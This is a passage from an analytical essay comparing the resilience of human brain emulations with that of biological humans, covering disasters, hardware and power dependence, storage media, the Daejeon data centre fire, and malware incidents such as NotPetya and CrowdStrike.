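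However, there is little reason to expect this disaster. Oxygen makes up 21 per cent of the atmosphere, and none of the hazards that Jehn and colleagues reviewed would remove it. People could also survive in sealed shelters, though only as many as the shelters could supply with air and food. Zach Weinersmith, co-author of a book on space settlement, told 80,000 Hours that even after a severe climate disaster, keeping a small group of people alive would be much easier underground or underwater than on Mars.

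### What people can do without factories

Emulations would be more likely than people to survive the disasters covered so far, which threaten bodies and harvests, but less likely to survive a lasting worldwide loss of electricity and industry.

A global collapse of industry and electrical power would kill a great many biological humans, because cities depend on constant deliveries of food, and modern farms on fuel and fertiliser. But according to Jehn and colleagues, regions that use few fertilisers and pesticides would probably keep producing about as much food as they do now. Smallholder farmers already rely mainly on sunlight, soil, rain and their own labour. Running emulations would all stop when they lost power.

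Industrial production can also fall by much more than the share of capacity damaged, because factories depend on one another. In the Second World War, damage to about 30 per cent of Japan's industrial capacity cut production by around 80 per cent. Similarly, a data centre that loses its transformers is useless even if every processor still works, whereas a farming village can lose most of its tools and still feed itself with the rest.

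With only food and water, the human body heals cuts, knits bones and fights off most infections. Two healthy adults can also produce a new person without any manufacturing. By contrast, operators usually replace their servers within a decade, and the replacements come from some of the most complicated factories ever built.

People's immune systems vary genetically, so an infection that kills one person may barely affect another. Emulations made from many different brains would have different minds, but they might all run on the same emulator program and the same type of chip, so a single flaw in either could affect them all.

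Finally, more than 8 billion people live across every continent, so a disaster that killed all but one in a million would leave about 8,000. The first emulations would probably be few and live in a handful of data centres, because scanning and running them would be expensive. Later generations might outnumber people and spread further, but they would need suitable machines wherever they went, whereas people have lived in deserts, rainforests and the Arctic with Stone Age tools.

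Humans could still go extinct. Over 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct, including every other member of our genus. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the typical human-like species lasted roughly 620,000 years, or 970,000 after allowing for gaps in the fossil record. But those species lacked modern science, medicine and food stores.

### Growing back from a few survivors

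Biological survivors have to include enough people to form a healthy breeding population. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin suggested that a population needs about 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and about 500 to keep enough genetic variation over the long term. Other conservation biologists have since proposed doubling both numbers. These figures assume an idealised population in which everyone is equally likely to have children, so a real one usually needs to be several times larger. Rodriguez's 800,000 survivors would easily be enough if they could find each other, but if they were scattered across the world in bands of thirty, many bands might die out before they met anyone else.

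Human ancestors may once have come close to these limits. *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023) used the genomes of 3,154 living people to estimate that only about 1,280 breeding individuals were alive between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. If so, a small population can last more than 100,000 years and still have billions of descendants.

The evidence for this bottleneck is disputed. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) argue in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya* that the result is probably a statistical artefact. Cousins and Durvasula (2025) found in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* that a model without the bottleneck fits the data better. The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* includes another objection, that fossils from many parts of the world suggest limited effects.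 Members of the original team replied to the statistical criticisms in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Hao, Shao and colleagues, 2026), where they tested their method on a very large set of simulations and still defended the bottleneck. If the critics are right, our ancestors were safer than the bottleneck implies, but we lose the best example of people recovering from such small numbers.

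Recovery would be slow in any case. At 2 per cent a year, roughly the fastest the world's population has ever grown, 800,000 people would take about 465 years to reach 8 billion, and at 1 per cent about 930 years. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) notes that a child takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive in many jobs. Raising one in the United States cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years.

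A digital mind, by contrast, can be copied quickly, and the copy has all the skills of the original. If a saved emulation takes up 2 petabytes, a network link of 100 gigabits per second could transmit it in under two days. Emulations don't need a breeding group, so a single copy is enough to start from, though it would restore only one person.

Sotala describes how digital minds might gain power in a working economy, where copying requires only access to hardware. After a disaster, hardware might be impossible to buy. Sotala cites estimates that running one emulation in real time would take between 10^18 and 10^25 basic calculations per second. Sotala also imagines a digital mind that needs only 10^13 calculations per second and runs 12,000 copies of itself on hacked personal computers, each a hundred times faster than those of 2012. That network could perform about 1.2 × 10^17 calculations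 per second in total, so even on the lowest estimate it would run a single human emulation at about an eighth of normal speed. Survivors might therefore struggle to run even one emulation at full speed on thousands of computers salvaged from offices and homes.

The true minimum population for emulations is therefore the number of workers, human or otherwise, needed to keep an electronics industry going. Estimates for Mars settlements are a rough guide, because a settlement that lost contact with Earth would also have to make everything it needed. Weinersmith thinks this would take around a million people, and perhaps many more. The lowest estimate he found was 100,000, which assumed great advances in robotics. Both figures are far higher than the number needed for genetic reasons. Emulations could fill many of the jobs by copying themselves if they had robots to work with and enough computers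 to run the copies, but they could not fall back on subsistence farming while they rebuilt.

The table compares biological humans and emulations, assuming that emulations still depend on humans for maintenance. The entries for humans draw on the historical record, models and expert judgement, while those for emulations are inferences from existing computers.

| Hazard | Biological humans | Emulations that depend on human maintenance |
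|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | Could kill many people, but extinction is very unlikely | No direct harm; outages if too many workers die or stay at home |
| Engineered pandemic | Could be far deadlier; expert estimates of the extinction risk differ widely | No direct harm; running copies stop if too few people survive to maintain the power supply |
| Nuclear war and winter | Famine could kill billions in some models; survivors likely, especially in the Southern Hemisphere | Blasts destroy some sites; the rest may lose power, staff and spare parts |
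| Large asteroid impact | Famine after a severe impact; extinction possible but impacts of this size are very rare | Sites near the impact or resulting tsunami destroyed; others suffer from the collapse of industry |
| Supervolcano | Regional devastation and crop failures; humans have survived such eruptions before | Ash and broken cables disrupt some sites; others depend on how well the economy holds up |
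| Extreme climate change | Heat and crop failure could make large areas uninhabitable; direct extinction looks unlikely | Higher cooling costs; greater danger from war or economic collapse |
| Loss of breathable air | Everyone outside sealed shelters dies; no known hazard would cause it quickly | Processors unharmed, but fuel-burning generators stop and maintenance ends |
| Lasting loss of electricity and industry | Heavy losses in cities; many subsistence farmers survive | All running copies stop; stored copies remain until they decay or somebody rebuilds the machines |

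## What do emulations depend on that could fail everywhere at once?

Copies in a hundred cities fail independently only if the power supplies, repair crews and chip makers they depend on also fail independently. A running emulation needs electricity, cooling, processors, storage, spare parts and someone to install them, and other sites can't restore it without a network. Losing power or cooling would stop it within minutes or days. Losing the supply of new processors would take years to stop it, but could affect every site because a few companies make those processors for the whole world.

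### How large a machine one mind needs

Sotala cites estimates that running one emulation in real time would take between 10^18 and 10^25 calculations per second. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision calculations per second and draws up to 700 watts. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while one emulation at the bottom of the range would need 1,000 of these chips and 0.7 megawatts, about as much power as several hundred homes use. At 10^22 calculations per second, it would need 10 million chips and 7 gigawatts, the output of roughly seven large nuclear reactors.

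Memory may be a tighter limit than processing speed. The model of one mind would take up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding it would take 16,000 to 33,000 chips unless the builders kept most of it in cheaper, slower memory. Newer chips are faster and have more memory, but early emulations would probably still need very large computers.

Large computers break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Meta could restart from the last saved state, and an emulation's operators could do the same, as long as somebody kept replacing failed parts.

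### How long emulations would last without each link

Electricity is the most urgent need. Data centres usually have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators with enough fuel for a day or a few days, after which they depend on deliveries. Grids are large but not global: the contiguous United States has three main ones, and most of continental Europe shares one. In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power within seconds, while most of Europe kept its supply. Repairs could take much longer than the fuel lasts, because a replacement extra-high-voltage transformer can take years to arrive. The United States has about 2,000 of these transformers, according to *GIC–Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025).

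Without cooling, a densely packed server room overheats in minutes and the processors shut themselves down. Each site has its own cooling equipment, so a worldwide failure is unlikely, but weather can affect a whole region. Google and Oracle had to switch off machines in London during the July 2022 heatwave.

An emulation can think without a network. If the undersea cables were cut, each site would keep running for as long as its hardware lasted, but no site could send a copy to replace one lost elsewhere.

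Nobody knows how long a data centre could run without staff. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off Orkney for two years. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land, perhaps because the container held dry nitrogen and no people were there to bump the equipment. People on shore still maintained the power supply. The experiment suggests that well-protected servers can go years without repair, but an emulation spread over thousands of closely linked chips would need software that could work around every failure.

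Cloud companies typically write off servers after five or six years, though many machines last longer. Backblaze, a storage company that publishes its failure records, loses 1 to 2 per cent of its disks in most years. If 5 per cent of a site's processors failed for good each year and nobody replaced them, half would be left after 13 or 14 years and a tenth after 45. The site could run fewer minds, or run them more slowly, as its machines failed.

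Production of new processors is highly concentrated. By common estimates, Taiwan makes around nine-tenths of the most advanced ones, nearly all of them at one company, TSMC. A Dutch company, ASML, builds all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make most of the world's computer memory. A war or earthquake in Taiwan would not immediately stop any running emulation, but it would limit how long every site in the world could keep replacing worn-out processors, and having extra copies would not extend that time.

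### Electromagnetic pulses and solar storms

A nuclear weapon exploding high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse in three stages. Horton (2019) describes them in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, written for the Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund. The first, E1, rises in about 2.5 billionths of a second and can reach 50,000 volts per metre at the worst location. Cables pick it up like antennas and carry the surge into computers and control equipment. The second, E2, resembles a nearby lightning strike, and Horton expects it to do no harm to the transmission system.

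E3 is much slower and weaker, at tens of volts per kilometre, but it adds up to thousands of volts along a hundred-kilometre line. Birchfield, in research for EPRI, explains that E3 pushes slowly varying currents through transformers, whose iron cores then saturate for part of each cycle. The transformers heat up, distort the current and absorb more of the reactive power that a grid needs to maintain its voltage. The voltage may then collapse, and some transformers may be damaged.

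A solar storm has much the same effect as E3. When material thrown off by the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, the changing field drives currents through long power lines. A solar storm has no equivalent of E1, so the main danger to a computer on the ground is losing its power supply.

The best-known test of an electromagnetic pulse on civilian equipment was accidental. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead, Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific. According to Futurescience's *EMP History*, the pulse knocked out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, 1,445 kilometres away, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telephone company's microwave link. At most 3 per cent of the streetlights failed, and workers easily replaced the fuses. A Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Did high-altitude EMP (electromagnetic pulse) cause the Hawaiian streetlight incident*,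 calculated the voltage in one failed circuit and concluded that the pulse was responsible, which some people have doubted. The circuit happened to lie at an angle that let the voltage build up along the wire.

Starfish Prime, a high-altitude nuclear test in 1962, is a poor guide to the damage a similar burst would do now. Hawaii had no long transmission lines for E3, the slow part of the pulse, to act on, and microprocessors had not been invented. But a burst at that height is above the horizon for only about 3 per cent of the Earth's surface, so reaching every data centre would take dozens of warheads.

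Solar storms cover more ground. On 13 March 1989 one shut down Québec's grid. According to the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, several static compensators, which steady the voltage, tripped first. The voltage then swung more and more widely until the lines from the James Bay power stations failed, and within seconds the whole grid was down. Québec lost about 19,400 megawatts, and more than six million people had no power, according to *Effects of Geomagnetic Disturbances on the Bulk Power System* (2012), by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the continent's grids. Restoring service took over nine hours. *In March 1989, Québec experienced a blackout caused by a solar storm*, by the utility Hydro-Québec, attributes the grid's vulnerability to its very long lines and to the rock beneath them, which conducts so badly that the current induced by a storm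 flows through the power lines instead.

The May 2024 storm, the strongest in two decades, did far less damage. Olson (2025) reported in *Gannon Storm* that the North American grid served all its connected load throughout the three days. According to NERC's *May 2024 Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Review Plan* (2024), operators had early warning and special procedures, and saw only isolated effects on transformers and other equipment. This is encouraging evidence that preparation helps, but the 2024 storm was weaker than the one in 1989, and the 1859 Carrington event was probably stronger than either.

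Experts disagree about what a worse storm would do. Lauby (2012) presented NERC's conclusion that the most likely result is unstable or collapsing voltage, with damage to some transformers depending on their design and condition. Kappenman, an engineer who has long studied the threat, is more alarmed. He argues that in 1989 the US grid nearly collapsed from the mid-Atlantic states to the Pacific Northwest.

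Experts disagree more sharply about nuclear pulses. EPRI modelled a one-megaton burst at 200 kilometres and an E3 field of 35 volts per kilometre. It found that a regional voltage collapse was possible but that widespread damage to large transformers was unlikely. According to POWER Magazine, EPRI found no support for warnings of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years. A task force of military, government and industry specialists rejected EPRI's conclusions in *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). It cited Soviet test data implying a field of up to 85 volts per kilometre, and objected that EPRI had assumed a single weapon at a height that weakens the pulse.

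Test results from EPRI and a congressional commission also conflict. EPRI found that protective relays, which disconnect faulty lines, malfunctioned at 15,000 to 80,000 volts, while the commission had found upsets and damage at 3,000 to 5,000. EPRI had not said which models it tested, so outsiders could not tell whether the equipment or the method caused the difference. EPRI also studied only transmission, but Horton told EPRI Journal that a real pulse "would hit everything", which for an emulation includes the data centre and its generators.

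The length of the blackout matters more to emulations than its size, because their generators have only a few days of fuel. A repeat of Québec's nine-hour blackout would only inconvenience them, but one lasting several months would stop every site in the region that couldn't produce its own power.

Equipment is fairly easy to protect from the pulse itself. In EPRI's tests, control buildings with metal on all six sides shielded relays well enough, and surge suppressors and fibre-optic cables also help. Stored tape needs less protection, because even at 50,000 volts per metre, E1's magnetic field is only about three times as strong as the Earth's, over a thousand times too weak to erase modern tape. The pulse is more likely to damage the drive that reads the tape.

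### Stored copies

A stored copy needs no power, so it can outlast a blackout, though some media need a cool, dry room. The table shows what storing one human emulation would require, assuming it takes up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. Researchers estimated the lifetimes for film, glass and DNA by heating samples to speed up ageing and then extrapolating, since no one has been able to test them over centuries.

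| Medium | Claimed lifetime | Amount for one emulation | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic disk | About 5 to 10 years | 65 to 130 disks of 20 terabytes | A computer, if the disk's own motor and electronics still work |
| Magnetic tape | Up to 30 years | 73 to 145 cartridges of 18 terabytes | A tape drive of a compatible generation |
| Film (Piql, Norway) | About 2,000 years in ideal conditions | $39–78 million worth, at $30 per gigabyte | A camera and a computer |
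| Quartz glass (Microsoft's Project Silica) | Over 10,000 years | 186 to 372 plates of 7 terabytes | A specialised optical reader and a computer |
| DNA, dried and sealed | Hundreds to thousands of years, longer if frozen | About 10 milligrams in theory; very expensive to write | A DNA sequencer and a computer |

Storing a mind on many tapes also raises the chance that part of it will be lost. If a copy fills 70 tapes and each has a 1 per cent chance of being unreadable, the chance that all 70 can be read is about half. Some tapes in a box can fail while others survive, so the owner can add spares from which to reconstruct the missing ones.

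Long-lived media postpone the decay of a stored copy, but the drives that can read it may disappear first. LTO-10 tape drives, which arrived in 2025, can't read tapes from any earlier generation, although people still have the older drives. Whoever restores the engineer also needs the emulator program, a description of the file format and a computer large enough to run her.

If she encrypted her copies because she feared theft, running them also requires the key. Losing it makes every copy unusable at once. The key therefore has to be hidden in as many separate places as the tapes, which gives a thief more chances to find it. Finally, someone or something has to decide to start her. Survivors who find a copy on glass that could last 10,000 years may not know what it is, or may need their electricity for other things.

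In *Digital Immortality*, a proposal for reconstructing people from records of their lives, Turchin (2018) notes that information lasts only if people copy it faster than it decays. Tape needs recopying about every 30 years. If 800,000 survivors of a catastrophe and their descendants took 465 years or more to rebuild the world's population, they would have to recopy the tapes at least fifteen times, using machines they might no longer be able to make. Glass storage could last that long without recopying, but people could read it only after regaining advanced optics and computing.

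### The fire in Daejeon

On 26 September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon destroyed records that had no second copy. The fire started with work meant to make the centre safer. Batteries had caused a fire at another data centre in 2022, so managers hired contractors to move the backup batteries away from the servers and into the basement. The contractors passed the work to unregistered firms (Financial News, 2026, *BAI: Illegal Subcontracting Caused National Information Resources Service Fire*). State auditors found that workers had cut the power to only one of eight battery racks (Kim, 2026, *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*).

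The fire gutted one server room but stopped all 709 systems at the centre. Full recovery took 95 days, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The managers had set no target times for recovery, and 12 of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore.

Having a backup often made no difference. Kim reports that 237 systems lost both their original and backup storage because the two were in the same room. A week after the fire, officials had listed only 96 systems as directly damaged, so the two counts must measure different things. All the services eventually returned, so many of the 237 presumably had other copies or could be rebuilt. Only 54 systems had a disaster recovery system, and operators used seven of those recovery systems.

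The permanent losses included data from the fire agency and the G-Drive, a shared store for civil servants' working files. The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports that the G-Drive held 858 terabytes and had 125,000 actual users. Another report in the same newspaper puts the number of civil servants who lost files at about 191,000, and nobody seems to have reconciled the two numbers. The lost data can't have equalled 22 trillion pages, as claimed, because that would leave under 40 bytes per page. Officials believed that all final reports survived in a separate system for approvals and reporting.

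Auditors found that the centre had not backed up the G-Drive because it held a large volume of unstructured data. One human emulation would be 1.5 to 3 times as large as the G-Drive, so a manager trying to save money would have the same reason not to back it up. A year after the fire, the government was still planning to have disaster recovery in place for 97 major systems by 2028, according to Han (2026), in *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*.

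### The smallest site that could look after itself

South Korea could buy new servers, but nobody could after a worldwide industrial collapse. The formula µ^N would then no longer apply, and extra sites would help much less.

If no site is self-sufficient, adding more sites delays the emulations' extinction by decades but doesn't prevent it. Suppose each site runs for ten years on average before something irreplaceable breaks, and sites fail randomly and independently. The last of N sites then survives for an average of 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) years. One site lasts 10 years, ten last 29, a hundred last 52 and a thousand last 75. Beyond ten sites, each tenfold increase adds only about 23 years. Real hardware also wears out with age, so the sites would probably fail closer together than this model predicts.

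A self-sufficient site would need a power station and the means to rebuild it, cooling, computers, the factories to make every part that wears out, raw materials or scrap to supply them, and robots or people to do the work. Processors are the hardest parts to make. A leading-edge chip factory costs around $20 billion, and each extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine it uses has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers.

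The site could make simpler chips instead, but emulations would run much more slowly on them. A processor from the early 1990s performed very roughly 10^8 calculations per second, so even on the lowest estimate one emulation would need 10 billion of them to run in real time. With 10 million, it would run at a thousandth of normal speed, and one day of its experience would take nearly three years. A mind that slow could plan but couldn't supervise a repair, so ordinary automation or biological humans would have to run the factory.

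Stockpiling is much easier. If a mind needs 1,000 processors and 5 per cent fail each year, 5,000 spares would last a century, assuming they don't deteriorate in storage. Pumps, power supplies and memory would need stockpiles too. A century might be long enough for human survivors to rebuild some industry, or for the emulations to do so if they had capable robots, but the emulations would need newly made parts once the spares ran out.

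Nobody knows how many workers a site would need. Weinersmith's range for an isolated Mars settlement, from 100,000 people to a million or more, is a reasonable starting point. Emulations don't eat or raise children, so a site would need fewer industries, but it would have to build a computer for every worker. The only convincing test would be to cut off a site's supplies for longer than its machines last, and nobody has tried anything close to this.

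### Sites beyond Earth

A settlement on the Moon or Mars would escape many of the disasters that could reach every site on Earth, including an asteroid impact, a nuclear war and the failure of the world's power grids. Emulations seem well suited to living there, since they need no air and can travel as data. But they can be sent as data only to a place that already has a receiver and a computer to run them, so rockets would have to carry the first machines, and probably the first emulations.

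Current links are also slow. In April 2024, NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent data to Earth by laser at 25 megabits per second from 226 million kilometres away, about the average distance to Mars. At that rate, one emulation would take between 13 and 26 years to transmit. A rocket could carry the same mind on 130 disks in about seven months. Faster lasers will presumably shorten the transmission time, and a settlement that already held everyone's saved state would only need updates.

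A distant site still depends on Earth if it imports its processors from there. Suppose, for illustration, that Earth's industry has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing this century. With a hundred lunar data centres that rely on parts from Earth, the chance of eventually losing all emulations would still be about 1 per cent. One self-sufficient settlement with an independent 10 per cent chance of failing over the same period would reduce it to 0.1 per cent. Making a site self-sufficient would be harder on the Moon or Mars than on Earth. Neither has a global magnetic field or a thick atmosphere to keep out radiation, which corrupts memory and damages chips, and neither has abandoned cities from which to salvage spare parts.

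Copies stored off Earth, like those stored on Earth, depend on someone to retrieve them. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, has sent archives to the Moon that may last a very long time. Some are engraved in nickel so that a reader needs only magnification, but someone would first have to reach them.

John Smart, a futurist who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, is much more optimistic. He argues that emulated minds would be as safe as the whole network of their backups, and that once people store minds redundantly on and off Earth, existential risks "become negligible". He connects this to a broader belief that the universe tends to protect advanced complexity, and thinks existential risk researchers overlook this tendency.

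Smart is right that a mind is as safe as its network of backups, but that network includes the factories, power stations and repair crews that keep the backups usable. If each of several worlds could maintain itself, a natural disaster on any one of them would pose very little danger to the whole population, and his conclusion would be reasonable for that class of risk. But if only Earth can make processors and its factories stop, no world could replace its processors as they wore out. The radio and laser links that let settlements restore one another's copies could also spread harmful data between them.

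## Could an attacker or malicious software erase every copy?

A network that lets one site restore a mind at another can also carry an instruction to delete it. Eckersley and Sandberg pointed out in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that malicious software could erase emulations without harming the computers they run on. One program can erase the emulations on thousands of machines almost as easily as on one, whereas a murderer has to reach each victim with a weapon. Emulations might therefore be easier to kill than people, even though they are immune to disease and famine.

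Nobody has attacked an emulation, so the evidence comes from attacks and accidents involving ordinary computers.

### What an attacker would gain

Erasing an emulation leaves a working computer behind. The attacker could use it to run copies of another mind, including their own, so each successful attack could add to the workforce for the next. Eckersley and Sandberg, who called one of their scenarios "The Attacker Always Wins", therefore thought the danger depended on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, but its arrival is more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal.

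In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, Eckersley said that rival groups of emulations might have reason to attack first, and that such attacks could escalate unexpectedly. A group would have reason to attack first if it could lose all its members in a surprise attack.

Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on security. Publishing the technology should make it safer if owners can keep the computers secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively leaned towards the view that the computers can be secured, and so favoured open research and open-source software.

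A case from 2024 supports both sides. Someone who had spent more than two years earning trust within the open-source project XZ Utils hid a backdoor in its software. The altered version was on its way into many Linux systems when Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and traced the cause, which would have been much harder if the code had been secret. Open source would also help protect stored copies of emulated minds, because an attacker could hardly make them useless by deleting the emulator if thousands of people had it.

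An attacker may already have access to the computer an emulation runs on. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's warning that an emulation's software can be "erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". That includes the company that owns the computer, its administrators and any government that can give them orders. Chomanski argues that someone is less vulnerable if several independent parties can supply what they need, and therefore prefers many competing hosts to a single central host. If one company hosts all the engineer's running copies and backups, a dishonest employee might be able to delete them all, however far apart the data centres are.

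### How one attack could reach many copies

Most of the world's computers run a small number of operating systems, because software is expensive to write and almost free to copy. Emulators would probably be at least as uniform, since it would take a lot of work to check that a new one reproduced minds faithfully. Sites with separate power stations and repair crews might then all share a software flaw, and in the correlated-loss formula they would count as little more than one site.

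Updates can spread a new flaw faster than anyone can react. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its software. The file required 21 inputs but the program supplied only 20, so the program read memory it should not have and Windows crashed. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the file was live for 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that it affected 8.5 million devices, under 1 per cent of all Windows machines, including computers at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

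The CrowdStrike failure was an accident that left customers' files on their disks. Emulations on those machines would have stopped and later resumed, losing whatever they had experienced since their last save. The failure is good evidence of how far and fast an update can spread, but weak evidence about permanent loss. An attacker with the same access could have sent an instruction to delete files.

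NotPetya came closer to erasing every copy of something. Attackers released this malware in June 2017 through the update system of an accounting program widely used in Ukraine, and Western governments blame Russian military intelligence. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It soon spread to companies the attackers had probably never thought about, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that it crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of the damage within an hour.

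WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) reports that Maersk's staff found backups of almost all individual servers, made three to seven days before the attack, but none of the domain controllers, which determine who may use which systems. Maersk had about 150 of these, constantly copying data to one another so that any of them could stand in for the rest, and NotPetya wiped all but one. Had their failures been independent, with a 10 per cent chance each, the chance of losing all 150 would have been 1 in 10^150.

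The surviving copy was on a machine in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the malware arrived. The connection to Britain was so slow that sending the data would have taken days, and nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa. So an employee flew to Nigeria and handed a hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO* (2025), Banks, the former security chief, instead places the surviving server in Lagos, Nigeria, during a 48-hour outage. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* notes that the Ghana story comes from journalism, not an official forensic report. The location is therefore uncertain, but in both accounts a power cut saved the only good copy. BTW Media also reports that Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days and put its losses at $250–300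 million.

Maersk could recover because its employees were not on the network that NotPetya wiped. If they had been emulations running on those servers, nobody would have been left to look for a backup or carry it to London. The CrowdStrike repairs also depended on people, many of whom had to restart machines by hand. To recover from a similar attack, a population of emulations would need some members or biological humans whom the attack could not reach.

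Slow corruption could be worse than sudden deletion. Suppose the engineer's host saves her every day and keeps the last 30 saves. If malware subtly damages her memories for a month before anyone notices, all 30 saves will contain some of the damage. Saving more often wouldn't help, because the same number of saves would cover less time. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects them to be able to afford a save at least every five minutes of their own experience. But a typical emulation in the book runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so 1,000 of these saves would cover only five minutes of real time.

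Keeping saves of very different ages would be better. Twelve saves, with ages doubling from one day to 2,048 days, would go back more than five years and take up 16 to 31 petabytes. If the damage began three years ago, the engineer could return as she was before it but would lose everything she had learned since the last clean save.

Malware can also attack the means of running a copy. In 2018 a virus stopped production at several of TSMC's chip factories. The factories recovered within days, but the incident shows that malware could cause a chip shortage, just as an earthquake or a war could.

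### Why emulations might crowd together

All of this assumes that somebody has paid for copies in different places. Hanson thinks competition would lead running emulations to cluster. He forecasts that billions of them, perhaps trillions, would live mainly in a few dense cities made of computer racks and cooling pipes. Emulations that think a thousand times faster than humans need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other for natural conversation. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to cover that distance and return, which such a mind would experience as a tenth of a second. A colleague on another continent would seem to take more than a minute to answer.

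Hanson also expects most emulations to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to the available work. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most would descend from a few hundred. If a billion emulations came from a thousand originals, each original would have a million copies on average. Copies of one person would share weaknesses in judgement as well as in software, so a lie that persuaded one of them to open a locked system would probably work on many others.

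The first generation might have even fewer originals. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated when the necessary technologies might arrive. He noted that if scanning came last, a few brains might become the templates for many emulations. Scanning came last in 8 per cent of the simulations, but that figure depends heavily on his guesses about each technology. Eckersley and Sandberg thought that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them might produce a larger initial population, though they considered this one of their weaker predictions.

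Hanson expects large cities to lead to fewer small wars but more big ones. Poverty would make war more likely, while the emulations' greater age would make it less likely. They would not need to fear death as humans do, but they would still fear the destruction war causes. Hanson also warns that retired emulations, which run slowly because that is cheap, would depend on a stable civilisation and could die if it collapsed. Space would offer little refuge, since travel to other planets would seem intolerably slow to fast-running minds.

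Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* concludes more bluntly that a few big bombs could knock out the entire population. Bombs could plausibly destroy all the running copies, but whether that would eradicate the emulations depends on where they keep their archives and whether any computers survive elsewhere to run them. Emulations might all work in one city because distance delays conversation, but that delay hardly matters for backups, so they could still store copies on every continent.

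Having few originals would make this cheaper. Saving one copy of each of a thousand people would take 73,000 to 145,000 of the tape cartridges described earlier, which would fit in a single warehouse. That would preserve every lineage, but not what a million copies of each person had since learned.

Firms might not pay for the warehouse. In Hanson's forecast, competition pushes most wages close to the cost of staying alive. A firm that runs spare computers in a remote place has higher costs than its rivals every year, while the benefit of preventing extinction goes to everyone. Governments or insurers could require firms to keep distant copies, as regulators already require of some banks. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation and describes many of the book's conclusions as weak guesses, so the crowded cities are best treated as one plausible outcome. Still, they show that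 software may end up concentrated in very few places even if it can run anywhere.

### How well the defences work

Disconnecting a copy is the simplest defence, and it worked for Maersk by accident. Malware can't reach a tape on a shelf over a network. But the owner has to connect the storage occasionally to update it, and may then write damaged data to it. One solution is to have twelve vaults and update a different one each month. If someone notices corruption after five months, seven vaults still hold clean copies, but none do if it takes more than a year. Media that can't be rewritten, such as quartz glass, are safer because the owner writes each update to a new plate, leaving the old ones unchanged.

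A clean copy also needs a safe place to run. If the vault contains an old emulator program with the flaw the attacker used, and the malware is still on the network, the engineer may be erased again soon after she starts. The instructions for restoring her need an offline copy too. Maersk had a related problem because its index of backups was on an infected server.

Delaying updates can limit the damage from a faulty one, but it leaves known weaknesses open for longer. CrowdStrike's customers could choose to stay a version or two behind on its main program, but the faulty file was a different type of update that went to everyone. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages. If an emulator's developers updated a tenth of all sites each day, a flaw that caused immediate crashes would stop only the first tenth, but one that stayed hidden for two weeks would reach them all. NotPetya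 exploited a known weakness that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, so prompt updates would have slowed its spread, although it first arrived in an update itself.

Using different software at different sites should prevent one flaw from affecting them all. Maersk's Linux machines and mainframes escaped NotPetya, which attacked Windows. But programs developed separately can still share flaws. Knight and Leveson tested for this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) by asking 27 students at two American universities to write the same program independently. The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

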